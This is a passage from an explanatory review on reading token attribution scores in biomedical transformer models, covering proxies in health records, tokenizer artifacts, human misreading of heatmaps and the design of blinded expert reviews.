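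The list also does not identify causes of cancer. Zheng and colleagues cite research that links metformin to a lower risk of pancreatic cancer, yet metformin is the fifth most predictive drug among their high-risk patients, probably because people who take it have diabetes, which is associated with the cancer. A doctor who read the list as causes might stop prescribing a drug that may protect patients.

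## What experts need to know to read the top tokens

To read the pancreatic cancer list correctly, an expert needs to know why doctors prescribe metformin. Other lists require knowledge that a specialist may not have, such as how a hospital codes its drugs, which patients a study excluded, or how a tokenizer splits RNA sequences.

### The anaemia list

Besides the asthma tasks, Du and colleagues tested their health-record model, BERT-LER, on a public benchmark with the records of 6,739 Stanford patients. One of the benchmark's tasks is to predict whether a blood test for anaemia will be normal. BERT-LER did this well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.910.

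Most of the top tokens would not surprise a haematologist. Being female, very young or very old counted against a normal result, and so did gemcitabine, a chemotherapy drug. A high concentration of red blood cells counted towards one. The last link is almost true by definition, because doctors diagnose anaemia from the haemoglobin that red cells carry. It suggests the model found the most obvious evidence, but a haematologist can't learn anything about anaemia from it.

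Hydroxyurea also counted strongly towards anaemia. Du and colleagues found little support for this in the literature, and the source they cite describes a single patient. A haematologist would probably be less puzzled. Hydroxyurea suppresses the bone marrow, which makes red cells, and doctors prescribe it for sickle cell disease, which causes anaemia. The token could therefore stand for a side effect or for the disease behind the prescription. The difference matters to a patient because stopping the drug may reverse a side effect but won't cure sickle cell disease.

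The support for another token, functional gut disorders, is weaker than it looks. The token counted towards anaemia, which Du and colleagues call consistent with known links between gut disorders and anaemia. But the paper they cite is about inflammatory bowel disease, which damages the gut and can make it bleed. Doctors find no such damage in functional disorders, such as irritable bowel syndrome. To notice this, a reader has to know what the code covers and look up the reference.

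### The asthma list

The asthma list has 30 tokens, including codes for asthma severity, albuterol (a rescue inhaler), combination inhalers, montelukast (a tablet for preventing attacks), obesity and Black race. Du and colleagues find published support for nearly all of them, but a lung specialist also needs the study's appendix to judge the list.

According to the appendix, Du and colleagues inferred loss of asthma control from codes in the following year's records, without a doctor's assessment. Any one of three criteria was enough: six prescriptions for a rescue inhaler, a step up in treatment, or two outpatient visits with an asthma code. Two routine check-ups could therefore count as a loss of control. Earlier albuterol prescriptions and asthma codes may predict this outcome partly because doctors' prescribing and coding habits persist, which would help explain why they rank near the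 top.

Every patient also needed an asthma diagnosis to enter the study, so having some asthma code can't distinguish patients who lost control of their asthma from those who didn't, although the type of code can. Integrated gradients compares each code with a zero embedding, which stands for no code. An asthma code can therefore get a high average score even if it does little to separate the two groups.

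Some of the published explanations fit the study badly:

| Finding | Explanation by Du and colleagues | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| COPD, another lung disease, raises the predicted risk | COPD overlaps with asthma and makes severe attacks more likely | The study excluded patients with earlier evidence of COPD |
| Being aged 10 to 19 lowers it | Adolescents have fewer attacks than young children or older adults | The study excluded everyone under 18 |
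| Higher urea nitrogen and higher eGFR, two kidney measures, both lower it | Healthy kidneys go with fewer other illnesses | Failing kidneys lower eGFR but raise urea nitrogen |

The findings could still be real. Some COPD codes may have slipped through the filter, and 18- and 19-year-olds may do better than older adults. But the explanations either concern patients the study tried to exclude or fit only one of two results.

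Experts also need to know that the same drug can have many codes. BERT-LER's vocabulary contains 43,230 codes from one drug coding system and 22,866 from another, and albuterol inhalers appear under several codes from both. A reader who counts the albuterol entries as separate findings will overestimate the evidence. Du and colleagues advise interpreting them together.

Splitting a drug into several codes can also remove it from the list, because the adjusted score penalises rare tokens. Suppose a drug appears 120 times with a mean score of 0.4, and the minimum count k is 30. As a single token, its adjusted score is 0.4 × (1 − 30/120) = 0.3. If its uses are divided equally among four codes, each code appears 30 times and has an adjusted score of 0. A pharmacist could prevent this by grouping the codes by active ingredient before anyone computes the averages.

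### What a laboratory token stands for

Like the kidney test described earlier, any laboratory token may reflect where and why a doctor ordered the test. The number of tokens in a record is also a sign of illness. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Severely ill patients, those in class 4 of a standard scale, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as patients in the healthiest class.

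The timing of a test is also informative. Hospitals routinely take blood early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round, while a test at another hour often means that someone was worried about the patient. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the time of day of an order predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. It also describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that researchers attributed to the body clock. Later work traced at least part of it to more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

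Billing can change what a diagnosis code means. In an example from *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, patients who receive albumin, an expensive infusion, are more likely to get a billing code for sepsis than patients who receive a cheaper salt solution. Only the most severe cases in the salt solution group get the code, so a sepsis token indicates more serious illness in that group than in the albumin group.

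Experts who know how hospitals work can sometimes recognise a proxy. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes a pneumonia project in which a rule-based model learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real because hospitals would have admitted most of these patients immediately. If a transformer were trained on such records, a negative score for "asthma" could accurately reflect both the model and the data, but it could still be dangerous to send a patient home because of it.

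An ablation can help separate the effect of a test's result from the effect of the decision to order it. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Du and colleagues measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to BERT-LER's predictions. They compare BERT-LER with the variant that receives the tests without their results, and with a model that receives only diagnoses and demographic data. The table shows the ROC-AUC for five tasks.

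| Task | Full model | Tests without results | Diagnoses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaemia test | 0.910 | 0.787 | 0.688 |
| Low sodium test | 0.867 | 0.698 | 0.63 |
| Low platelet test | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.708 |
| Asthma exacerbation | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.665 |
| Loss of asthma control | 0.682 | 0.676 | 0.622 |

For anaemia, the results clearly matter, so a haematologist who explains why a high red cell count is reassuring is probably explaining something the model used. For loss of asthma control, the model keeps almost all of its improvement over the diagnosis-only model without the results.

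The ablation can't show what any single token stands for, because it removes the results of all tests at once. A model without the results may also rely more on other codes to compensate. The table doesn't show how much the orders contribute, because the diagnosis-only model lacks drugs and procedures as well as tests. Du and colleagues leave a separate analysis of each test's identity and value to future work, and for now a laboratory token's score combines the two.

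### A sensible list from a modest model

A ROC-AUC of 0.682 means that if we pick at random one patient who lost control of her asthma and one who did not, the model gives the first a higher risk about 68% of the time. The model therefore misses much of what determines who gets worse. Its top tokens can't show what it misses, and even a very weak model would have top tokens.

Du and colleagues' comparison of BERT-LER with RETAIN, an older network designed to be easier to interpret, shows that a list's plausibility may have little to do with the model's accuracy. On asthma, RETAIN's ROC-AUC was only 0.593, barely above chance, but its top features looked sensible and were much like BERT-LER's. On anaemia it reached 0.800, although Du and colleagues could not clearly link any of its top features to the condition. A clinician choosing between RETAIN's two models by their lists would have preferred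 the less accurate asthma model.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their attributions only qualitatively and did not formally test whether the attributions were faithful or stable. They also say the scores show predictive associations, not causes.

### Tokens without a meaning of their own

Chamorro-Parejo and Ramos (2026), in *A Transformers Analysis Pipeline (TrAP) to Evaluate LINE-1 RNA Sequence Content*, applied layer integrated gradients to tokens that, unlike clinical codes, have no names. LINE-1 is a DNA sequence about 6,000 letters long that can copy itself to new places in the genome. Their classifier labels short pieces of RNA, called reads, as coming from a human-specific LINE-1, another primate LINE-1 or neither. It classified 95.9% of the test reads correctly.

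Each token is a run of 17 letters, and the next token starts one letter later, so a read of 150 letters has 134 tokens. Most letters belong to 17 different tokens, which share the credit for any effect the letter has. Even an expert on LINE-1 could not look at one of these tokens and judge whether it should matter.

The tokenizer also discards information. It treats a run of letters and its reverse complement, the matching sequence on the opposite DNA strand, as the same, so it would merge AAG with CTT. It then sorts the merged runs into 65,536 tokens. There are about 8.6 billion possible 17-letter runs after merging, or about 131,000 per token. Only a fraction of these runs occur in human RNA, but a reader who sees an exact sequence in a heatmap still has more information than the network received.

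Chamorro-Parejo and Ramos computed scores for 900 reads, 300 from each class, with a PAD baseline and 50 steps. To give the scores a biological meaning, they aligned the tokens from the LINE-1 reads with a reference copy of LINE-1 whose regions biologists had annotated. They placed 97,418 tokens this way. For each of eight regions, they compared the region's share of the highest-scoring tenth of tokens with its share of all aligned tokens.

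The end of ORF2, a gene for a protein that LINE-1 needs to copy itself, was the only region with significantly more high-scoring tokens than expected. It had 1.16 times the expected number, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.29. If the region held 20% of all aligned tokens, for example, it would hold about 23% of the high-scoring ones.

Chamorro-Parejo and Ramos calculated the interval by resampling whole reads, which is sensible because overlapping tokens from one read are not independent. But they tested eight regions, and eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a one in three chance of at least one false positive. The interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, while a standard correction for eight tests would require a value below about 0.006.

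Chamorro-Parejo and Ramos offer two explanations for the enrichment. Most LINE-1 copies have lost their beginning, so the end of ORF2 survives in more copies, which may give the classifier more examples of it to use. The region also contains a part that LINE-1 needs in order to copy itself. A biologist would find the second explanation more interesting, but the scores don't provide evidence for one over the other. The researchers call their interpretation post hoc and say that finding out whether these tokens matter biologically would require experiments that alter the sequence.

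The paper also compares the attributions with the attention each token received in the last layer, and reports a rank correlation of 0.01. It concludes that attention is not a reliable guide to importance. But the correlation only shows that attention and integrated gradients can't both be good measures of importance. Without a deletion test, we can't tell which is better.

ORF0 is a short gene near the beginning of LINE-1, on the opposite strand. Because the tokenizer gives both strands the same tokens, no score can show that the classifier used ORF0 as a gene, rather than something else in the same place. Chamorro-Parejo and Ramos could only test whether tokens at that position scored highly. Those tokens were in the top tenth 0.57 times as often as expected, which was not significantly different from the rest of the surrounding region.

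### Ten models with the same tokenizer

*Characterizing highly conserved fragments in 3′UTRs via statistical and transfer learning approaches* uses tokens of 1 to 16 letters, which are easier to read. The 3′UTR is the part of a messenger RNA that follows the instructions for the protein. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish 3′UTR fragments that are almost identical across several mammals from other 3′UTR sequences.

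A well-known signal in this part of the RNA is ATTTA (AUUUA in RNA letters), where proteins that regulate the RNA can bind. The token TATTTATT contains the whole signal. The token TTTATT contains only the last four letters of the signal, but completes it whenever the previous token ends in A. A biologist therefore can't find out how much the model relied on ATTTA by looking it up in the ranking.

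Ranking tokens by their median score over ten models guards against one unusual training run, but all ten models used the same tokenizer and the same kind of input, so they can share errors. For example, each input included 100 letters on either side of the conserved fragment. The median fragment has 72 letters, so nearly three quarters of a typical input lies outside it, and a high-scoring token may not come from the fragment.

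The researchers then took the top 15 tokens and added the 49 with the most similar embeddings, for a total of 64. The added tokens were therefore chosen for their similarity to a high-scoring token, not for their own scores. Among sequences that the model classified with confidence, only 22 of the 64 tokens differed significantly in frequency between sequences with conserved fragments and those without. Ten of those 22 were more common in the sequences without conserved fragments.

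The researchers conclude that conserved fragments are rich in A and T, which they had already found by counting pairs of letters without a model. The agreement is reassuring, but it means that the attributions added little to the count. The classifier's performance was also modest, with a Matthews correlation of 0.50 on new sequences, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### One molecule, several spellings

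Chemists can test how much the scores depend on notation, because SMILES, a common text format for molecules, allows several spellings of the same molecule. Ethanol, for example, can be CCO or OCC. In *Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI*, Hartog, Krüger and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on SMILES to predict the result of the Ames test, which screens for substances that cause mutations. They wrote each molecule in several ways, computed scores with eight methods, put the atoms in the same order and compared the scores.

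The scores for a molecule often changed with its spelling, and integrated gradients was among the methods with the largest changes. Some of these changes may reflect real differences in how the classifier processed each spelling, because it had learned from only one standard spelling of each molecule. But when Hartog and colleagues trained the classifier on several spellings, the differences did not obviously shrink. Averaging the scores over spellings made the methods' results more similar.

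Hartog and colleagues also checked the scores against structural alerts, which are groups of atoms that experts have linked to mutations. Integrated gradients assigned these alerts about 20% of the total attribution on average. The share was about the same for a network with random weights, so it doesn't show that the trained model had learned any chemistry. Averaging over spellings made the scores more consistent but didn't increase the alerts' share.

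Hartog and colleagues suggest from these results that the explanations reflect the tokenizer more than what the model learned. That conclusion may be too strong, because two networks can give the alerts the same average share and still rank the atoms within each molecule differently. But the experiment shows that overlap with expert annotations means little without the same measurement on an untrained network.

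### Why almost any list can be explained

Du and colleagues explain the high scores for montelukast and combination inhalers by noting that doctors prescribe these drugs to patients whose asthma is harder to control. If the scores had been negative, they could have said that the drugs prevent attacks. Both explanations are reasonable, so finding one that fits the scores does not test them.

To judge how well a list matches the literature, experts need to know how many matches a random list would have. Suppose a researcher could find a supporting paper for 70% of all codes in a set of asthma records. A random list of 30 codes would then have 21 matches on average, and about one random list in six would have at least 24. So 24 matches out of 30 would be weak evidence that the model had found anything. None of the three biomedical studies above reports how many matches a random list would have.

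Geneticists know this problem from studies that scan genomes for signs of natural selection and produce a long list of genes. In *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling*, Pavlidis, Jensen and colleagues warn against relying on gene function to explain such lists and call for validation of the scans.

Language models make it even easier to produce explanations. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, GPT-4, a model from 2023, generated an explanation that linked all 36 genes in one set to the same process. The best-fitting term in a standard database covered only 11 of them. The 3′UTR researchers used published binding data to find proteins that attach to their fragments, then used a language-model tool to summarize what these proteins do together. The summaries repeatedly described them as regulating RNA together. But the data covered only proteins that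 bind RNA, so a random choice of such proteins would probably have produced a similar summary.

To avoid rationalizing the list after seeing it, an expert can first write down which tokens she expects and in which direction. An analyst can also show her a list with half of the directions reversed. If she explains the reversed results as easily as the real ones, her explanations are not evidence for the scores.

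### How much agreement adds

Researchers who publish such lists sometimes have evidence beyond the literature. The same tokens may score highly in several models, or high scores may fall in regions that biologists had annotated for other reasons. These checks are better than relying on the literature alone because they can fail. How much better depends on how much agreement there would be if the model had learned nothing relevant.

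Agreement between models is good evidence that they didn't pick their top tokens by chance. If two models each picked 30 tokens at random from 1,000, they would share about one on average, so even ten shared tokens would be unlikely to be a coincidence. Du and colleagues report that RETAIN and a model based on decision trees picked out many of the same asthma features as BERT-LER, though they don't give a count. They also interpret the comparisons inconsistently, since they treat RETAIN's agreement on asthma as support but its disagreement on anaemia as a shortcoming of RETAIN.

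Agreement between models is much weaker evidence against a proxy. All the asthma models learned from the same kind of records and the same outcome codes, so if a kidney test indicates a hospital stay, they can all learn that link. *Explainable AI for Infection Prevention and Control* (2025) has the same limitation, because it combines integrated gradients rankings from three kinds of network and several splits of one Irish hospital's data. Agreement between models trained at hospitals that order tests differently would be stronger evidence. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also combined scores from several training runs, but they ran deletion tests as well.

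Annotations let researchers fix the rule for a match before they see the scores. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) does this for patients' measurements over time. It uses an established scale of organ failure to label severe measurements, then calculates how well the attributions pick them out. Researchers can compare the result between methods, and no one has to come up with an explanation for each measurement. The result still measures plausibility, and the paper reports faithfulness separately.

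The LINE-1 study shows that an annotation can add little when the overlap is small. A randomly chosen token has a 10% chance of being in the highest-scoring tenth, and an enrichment of 1.16 raises this to 11.6% for a token from the end of ORF2. That is more informative than a literature match with no known error rate, but it gives a biologist little reason to pick out any particular token.

Chamorro-Parejo and Ramos could make their check more informative by repeating it on a network with random weights, as Hartog and colleagues did. If the enrichment stayed near 1.16, it would probably come from the tokenizer and the LINE-1 sequence rather than from anything the classifier had learned. If it fell to 1, training would be the more likely explanation, and they could next test whether changing letters at the end of ORF2 affects the classifier's predictions more than changing the same number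 of letters elsewhere.

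## What studies of people reading highlights have found

A cardiologist has to read the colour on "troponin" correctly before she can judge whether the word should have that colour. She then has to decide whether to trust the prediction. Researchers have run controlled studies of how people read highlights and how they decide whether to trust predictions, though mostly with crowdworkers instead of experts and often with attribution methods other than integrated gradients.

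### How people misread the colours

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 150 short English reviews to each of 50 crowdworkers. Some words had a darker red background than others, supposedly because they mattered more to a sentiment classifier. For each review, the crowdworkers rated one word's importance to the model from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so words with the same shade should have received the same rating on average.

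The shade had the largest effect on the ratings, but ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word fills a larger coloured box. They were lower in long sentences and higher for words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, unsure why a full stop would be important.

That comment suggests that people's ratings partly reflect how important a word seems to them. A cardiologist has firmer views about "troponin" than a crowdworker has about punctuation, so her knowledge could distort her reading of the highlights even more. However, Schuff and colleagues did not test experts.

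They repeated the study with 25 German speakers, random colours and a fact-checking task, and again found effects of word length and sentence length. Another 60 crowdworkers saw real integrated gradients scores for a sentiment classifier. Word length still distorted their ratings, but sentence length and emotional meaning no longer had a significant effect.

These 60 people saw a third of their reviews with a bar chart instead of colours. The bars removed the effect of word length, because every word got the same amount of space, but left most of the other distortions. For another third, the researchers adjusted the colours to offset the misreadings they expected. This stopped the ratings from drifting over the session but created a new distortion related to word length.

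Neighbouring words can also affect how important a word looks. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, asked 100 crowdworkers to rate how important words looked in Wikipedia sentences. The colours were random for 64 of them and showed SHAP scores for the other 36. With random colours, a word's rating moved towards the shade of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase, as "New" and "York" do, and away from it if they did not.

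With SHAP scores, the effect within phrases came from the word on the right instead. Two of the three significant results for random colours were also only just significant (p = 0.038 and 0.049), so the study is a poor basis for predicting how a particular heatmap will mislead someone. Jacovi and colleagues describe their study as proof that the problem exists in one common setting. A hospital can avoid part of the problem by giving "chest pain" a single score before showing the heatmap to a doctor.

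### Whether highlights help people catch mistakes

Even someone who reads the scores correctly may not make better decisions with them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with about 100 crowdworkers in each condition. The crowdworkers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, with help from a RoBERTa classifier. The researchers chose the reviews so that the classifier was right 84% of the time, about as often as people working alone.

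One group saw the classifier's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw highlights from LIME. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time without help, 89% with the answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the predicted class. The last two figures do not differ significantly. Without the first group, the researchers might have credited the highlights with an improvement that came from the classifier's answer.

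The average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews, highlights made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The same happened on law-school admission questions, where the explanations were short written arguments. On book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by about 5% when the classifier was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these errors themselves and had learned to rely on the classifier less.

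The researchers also tried highlighting evidence for both classes whenever the classifier was unsure. People agreed with the classifier less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Accuracy also did not improve significantly when one of the researchers picked the highlighted phrases by hand. Yet 70% of participants who saw the hand-picked phrases on beer reviews found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. In the comments the researchers analysed, 138 participants mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning.

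The crowdworkers in the study by Zafar and colleagues saw highlights without any prediction, and they did not clearly benefit from them either. Specialists might still benefit. A lawyer or clinician may notice a bad reason that a crowdworker would miss, or may find a plausible one more persuasive than a crowdworker would. Bansal and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to experts in fields such as medical diagnosis.

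### Finding a cue that nobody has mentioned

Developers often hope heatmaps will reveal shortcuts they don't know about. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted such shortcuts in images, for example by adding a hospital tag to all the hand X-rays in one age group. They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only some of the participants about possible shortcuts.

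The table shows the median answer on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

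The heatmaps made people more doubtful about the flawed model, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and would not keep the model out of use. Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected it. The paper calls the explanations ineffective. That is fair if the goal is rejection, but a drop from 4 to 3 might still prompt a careful developer to investigate.

Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients separately, without human readers. They measured how similar its heatmaps were to an ideal one that highlights only the planted tag, where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.67 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.46 for one that did not. For dog photographs, it was 0.79 and 0.77 respectively, so seeing the tag highlighted would have given a reader almost no basis for telling the two models apart.

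*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts after all. It measures whether explanations of flawed and sound models differ, but a person may not notice a difference that an algorithm can detect. Both papers' measures also require a sound model for comparison, which a hospital with only one classifier doesn't have.

### Side-effect reports in Sweden

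More recent work has involved experts, though not always as experimental subjects. In *Explainability for NLP in Pharmacovigilance*, Dürlich, Bergman and colleagues (2025), a team from the Swedish Medical Products Agency and academia, examined classifiers that decide whether a report of a suspected side effect is serious. They computed integrated gradients for 2,997 reports and four models, with a baseline of MASK tokens for the three BERT models. They did not compare assessors who saw highlights with assessors who did not, so the study can't show whether highlights improve decisions.

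Token attribution offers a good way to check whether a model has learned what experts look for. The agency's assessors already had a list of words for finding serious reports without a classifier. In a BERT model with extra pretraining on old reports, these words had an average score of 0.040, compared with 0.0015 for other words. Before the researchers trained the model for the task, the averages were 0.006 and 0.002, so the gap came mostly from that training.

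An assessor then relabelled 345 reports that two of the models had got wrong, and changed more than half of the labels. The original labels were wrong partly because of a rule that assessors should not downgrade a report if the sender marked it as serious. A pharmacist using a heatmap to explain these "errors" would often have been explaining a correct prediction.

While reading heatmaps of the relabelled reports, the researchers noticed that standard phrases from the reporting form, such as "reaction not treated", often counted against classifying a report as serious. These phrases appeared almost exclusively in reports from members of the public. All four models missed more of the serious reports from the public than from healthcare workers, with recall over 20% lower. The gap remained after the researchers corrected the labels.

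This is a good use of attributions, because the heatmaps suggested a problem and the error rates confirmed it. The gap could have other causes, such as the public's longer and less technical descriptions. Deleting the form phrases and rerunning the models would show how much those phrases contribute to the gap.

### Comparing highlights with evidence that coders marked

Medical coding allows larger tests of highlights. Coders read hospital notes and assign standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, and they must be able to point to the text that justifies each code. *MDACE* (2023) is a public set of hospital notes in which annotators marked this evidence, following a process close to professional coding.

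Researchers usually score a highlight by its overlap with the text a human coder marked. One measure is intersection over union (IoU), the number of tokens in both passages divided by the number in either. Suppose a note says "type 2 diabetes, well controlled", the coder marks "type 2 diabetes", and the method highlights "diabetes, well". If each word is one token, the passages share one token out of four, so the IoU is 0.25. The coder marked half of the highlighted words (precision), and the method highlighted a third of the marked words (recall).

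Whether this counts as a success depends on the overlap threshold. *From Documents to Spans* (2026) evaluated a language model that writes out its own evidence for each code. The model scored a hit 74.5% of the time if any overlap counted, but 54.2% if the IoU had to be above 0.5. These figures describe generated evidence, not attribution scores, but attribution studies must also choose an overlap threshold, and they must decide how high a token has to score to count as highlighted.

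Gradient-based highlights can do well by this standard. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, by Edin and colleagues (2024), reports explanations at least comparable in quality to those of a system trained on marked evidence. Its best method, AttInGrad, combines gradients times input with the network's attention weights, so the result does not apply to plain integrated gradients. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) later found that methods with and without such training both overlapped well with the evidence coders had marked, but training produced more exact matches.

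Overlap between a heatmap and a human coder's highlights measures only plausibility. If a classifier assigns the diabetes code because the note mentions metformin, a faithful heatmap would highlight "metformin" and score zero against a coder who marked only "type 2 diabetes".

*The Anatomy of Evidence* also found that the marked evidence partly overlaps with the codes' official descriptions. A program that searched each note for words from the description could therefore find some of the evidence without using the classifier. Studies of overlap should include such a program as a control.

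A plausible highlight is enough for some purposes. A medical coder looking for the passage that justifies a code can use one even if the classifier relied on something else, because she checks the code against the passage herself. But an auditor who wants to know whether the classifier will work at another hospital needs to know what it relied on.

### Benchmarks for features that experts recognise

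Marked evidence exists for few fields, so two related benchmarks try to measure expert agreement more widely. Jin, Havaldar and colleagues (2024), in *The FIX Benchmark*, cover six tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. They score groups of features, such as regions of an image or phrases in a text, because experts rarely think in single pixels or tokens:

FIXScore = (1/d) × Σ_{i=1…d} (average alignment of the groups that contain feature i)

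Here d is the number of features. A feature that belongs to no group gets 0. Where experts have marked features, as in the two medical image tasks, a group's alignment is its highest IoU with any marked feature. For the other tasks, including the two on text, experts helped define a scoring rule instead.

For example, an expert might mark "raised troponin" in the four-word text "raised troponin on admission". If a method returns two groups, "raised troponin" and "troponin on", the groups' alignments are 1 and 1/3. The four words then score 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, for an average of 0.5.

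A method that returned only the expert's phrase would also score 0.5, because "on" and "admission" would get 0. The score depends on coverage as well as agreement, and perfect features are guaranteed a score of 1 only if the expert's features cover the whole input. Jin and colleagues report that popular methods agreed poorly with expert knowledge. The formula doesn't include the model's behaviour, so a low score doesn't mean a method described the model badly.

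Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), in *T-FIX*, extend the idea to explanations that language models write in prose. Ten experts helped to draw up criteria for seven tasks. For predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, one criterion is that being over 65 makes rapid deterioration more likely. Another language model then scores each explanation:

1. Split the explanation into separate claims and merge repetitions.
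2. Give 0 to claims that the input doesn't support or that don't explain the prediction.
3. Match the remaining claims to the criteria and judge whether they meet each one fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0).
4. Give each claim its best score, then average over all claims.

An explanation with one full match, one partial match, one invented fact and one irrelevant claim would score (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.375.

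Havaldar and colleagues tested six language models available in January 2026, prompting each in four ways. Scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.92 on the two psychology tasks, but only from 0.30 to 0.56 on sepsis. The scores had no consistent link to the models' accuracy, so a clinician can't assume that a model whose explanations sound like a doctor's is more likely to be right. This is consistent with the results for RETAIN, a weak model that produced a sensible asthma list.

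The criteria may reflect the experts' own views less than they seem to. A language model drafted each list from the literature, and the experts left about 90% of the draft unchanged. They may have agreed with it, but people also tend to accept a reasonable draft they would not have written themselves.

### Designing a fair expert review

These studies suggest five conditions for a review whose results mean something. The table gives published examples for each.

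| Condition | Study that met it | Study that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Experts write down their expectations first | Dürlich and colleagues used a word list that assessors had made for sorting reports without the model | Du and colleagues looked for support in the literature after seeing the scores |
| Raters don't know which method or rank they are judging | Biologists in the heart-muscle study that Sanchez and Yu recommend did not know the ranks | Şerbetci and colleagues report no blinding in the German care study |
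| Random or wrong-model results serve as controls | The heart-muscle study included random gene pairs, and Dürlich and colleagues scored untrained models | Du and colleagues did not check how many random codes they could have explained |
| Raters see the context | Dürlich and colleagues read the words within whole reports | The German care study listed phrases on their own |
| Several people rate each item | Havaldar and colleagues had two annotators per example, though these were machine-learning students | One person rated the German phrases |

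Many papers still include no review of this kind. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Dhara and Sheth (2026) chose examples from a classifier of toxic comments and interpreted the SHAP and integrated gradients scores themselves. They conclude that integrated gradients takes more account of context because it spreads its scores over more words. But noise would also spread the scores, and a random control would have helped distinguish context from noise. *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support* (2024) does compare attributions for deaths in intensive care with a physician's opinion, but one physician can't show how much physicians differ.

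For the classifier that predicts long hospital stays, a hospital could ask four cardiologists to read a set of notes and write down which words should matter and in which direction. An analyst would then make three versions of each note: one with integrated gradients highlights from the real model, one with highlights from the same network trained on shuffled labels, and one with the same number of content words highlighted at random. Each cardiologist would see only one version of a note, with the whole text visible, and would not know where the highlights came from.

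Suppose the cardiologists approve 70% of the real highlights, 60% of those from the wrong model and 30% of the random ones. Then 30 of the 40 points by which the real highlights beat the random ones would have nothing to do with what the model learned about long stays. In a small review, the other 10 points could be due to chance. The hospital would need about 350 independent ratings of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 60%, and more if ratings by the same cardiologist tend to be alike.

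A larger gap would show that training made the highlights more plausible, but not that the cardiologists had learned anything about the model. To test that, the analyst could ask them to predict how the estimated risk changes when "raised troponin" becomes "normal troponin", then run the model on the edited note. A second group would make the same predictions after seeing the model's original output without highlights. If cardiologists learn something true about the model from the highlights, the group with highlights should be right more often.
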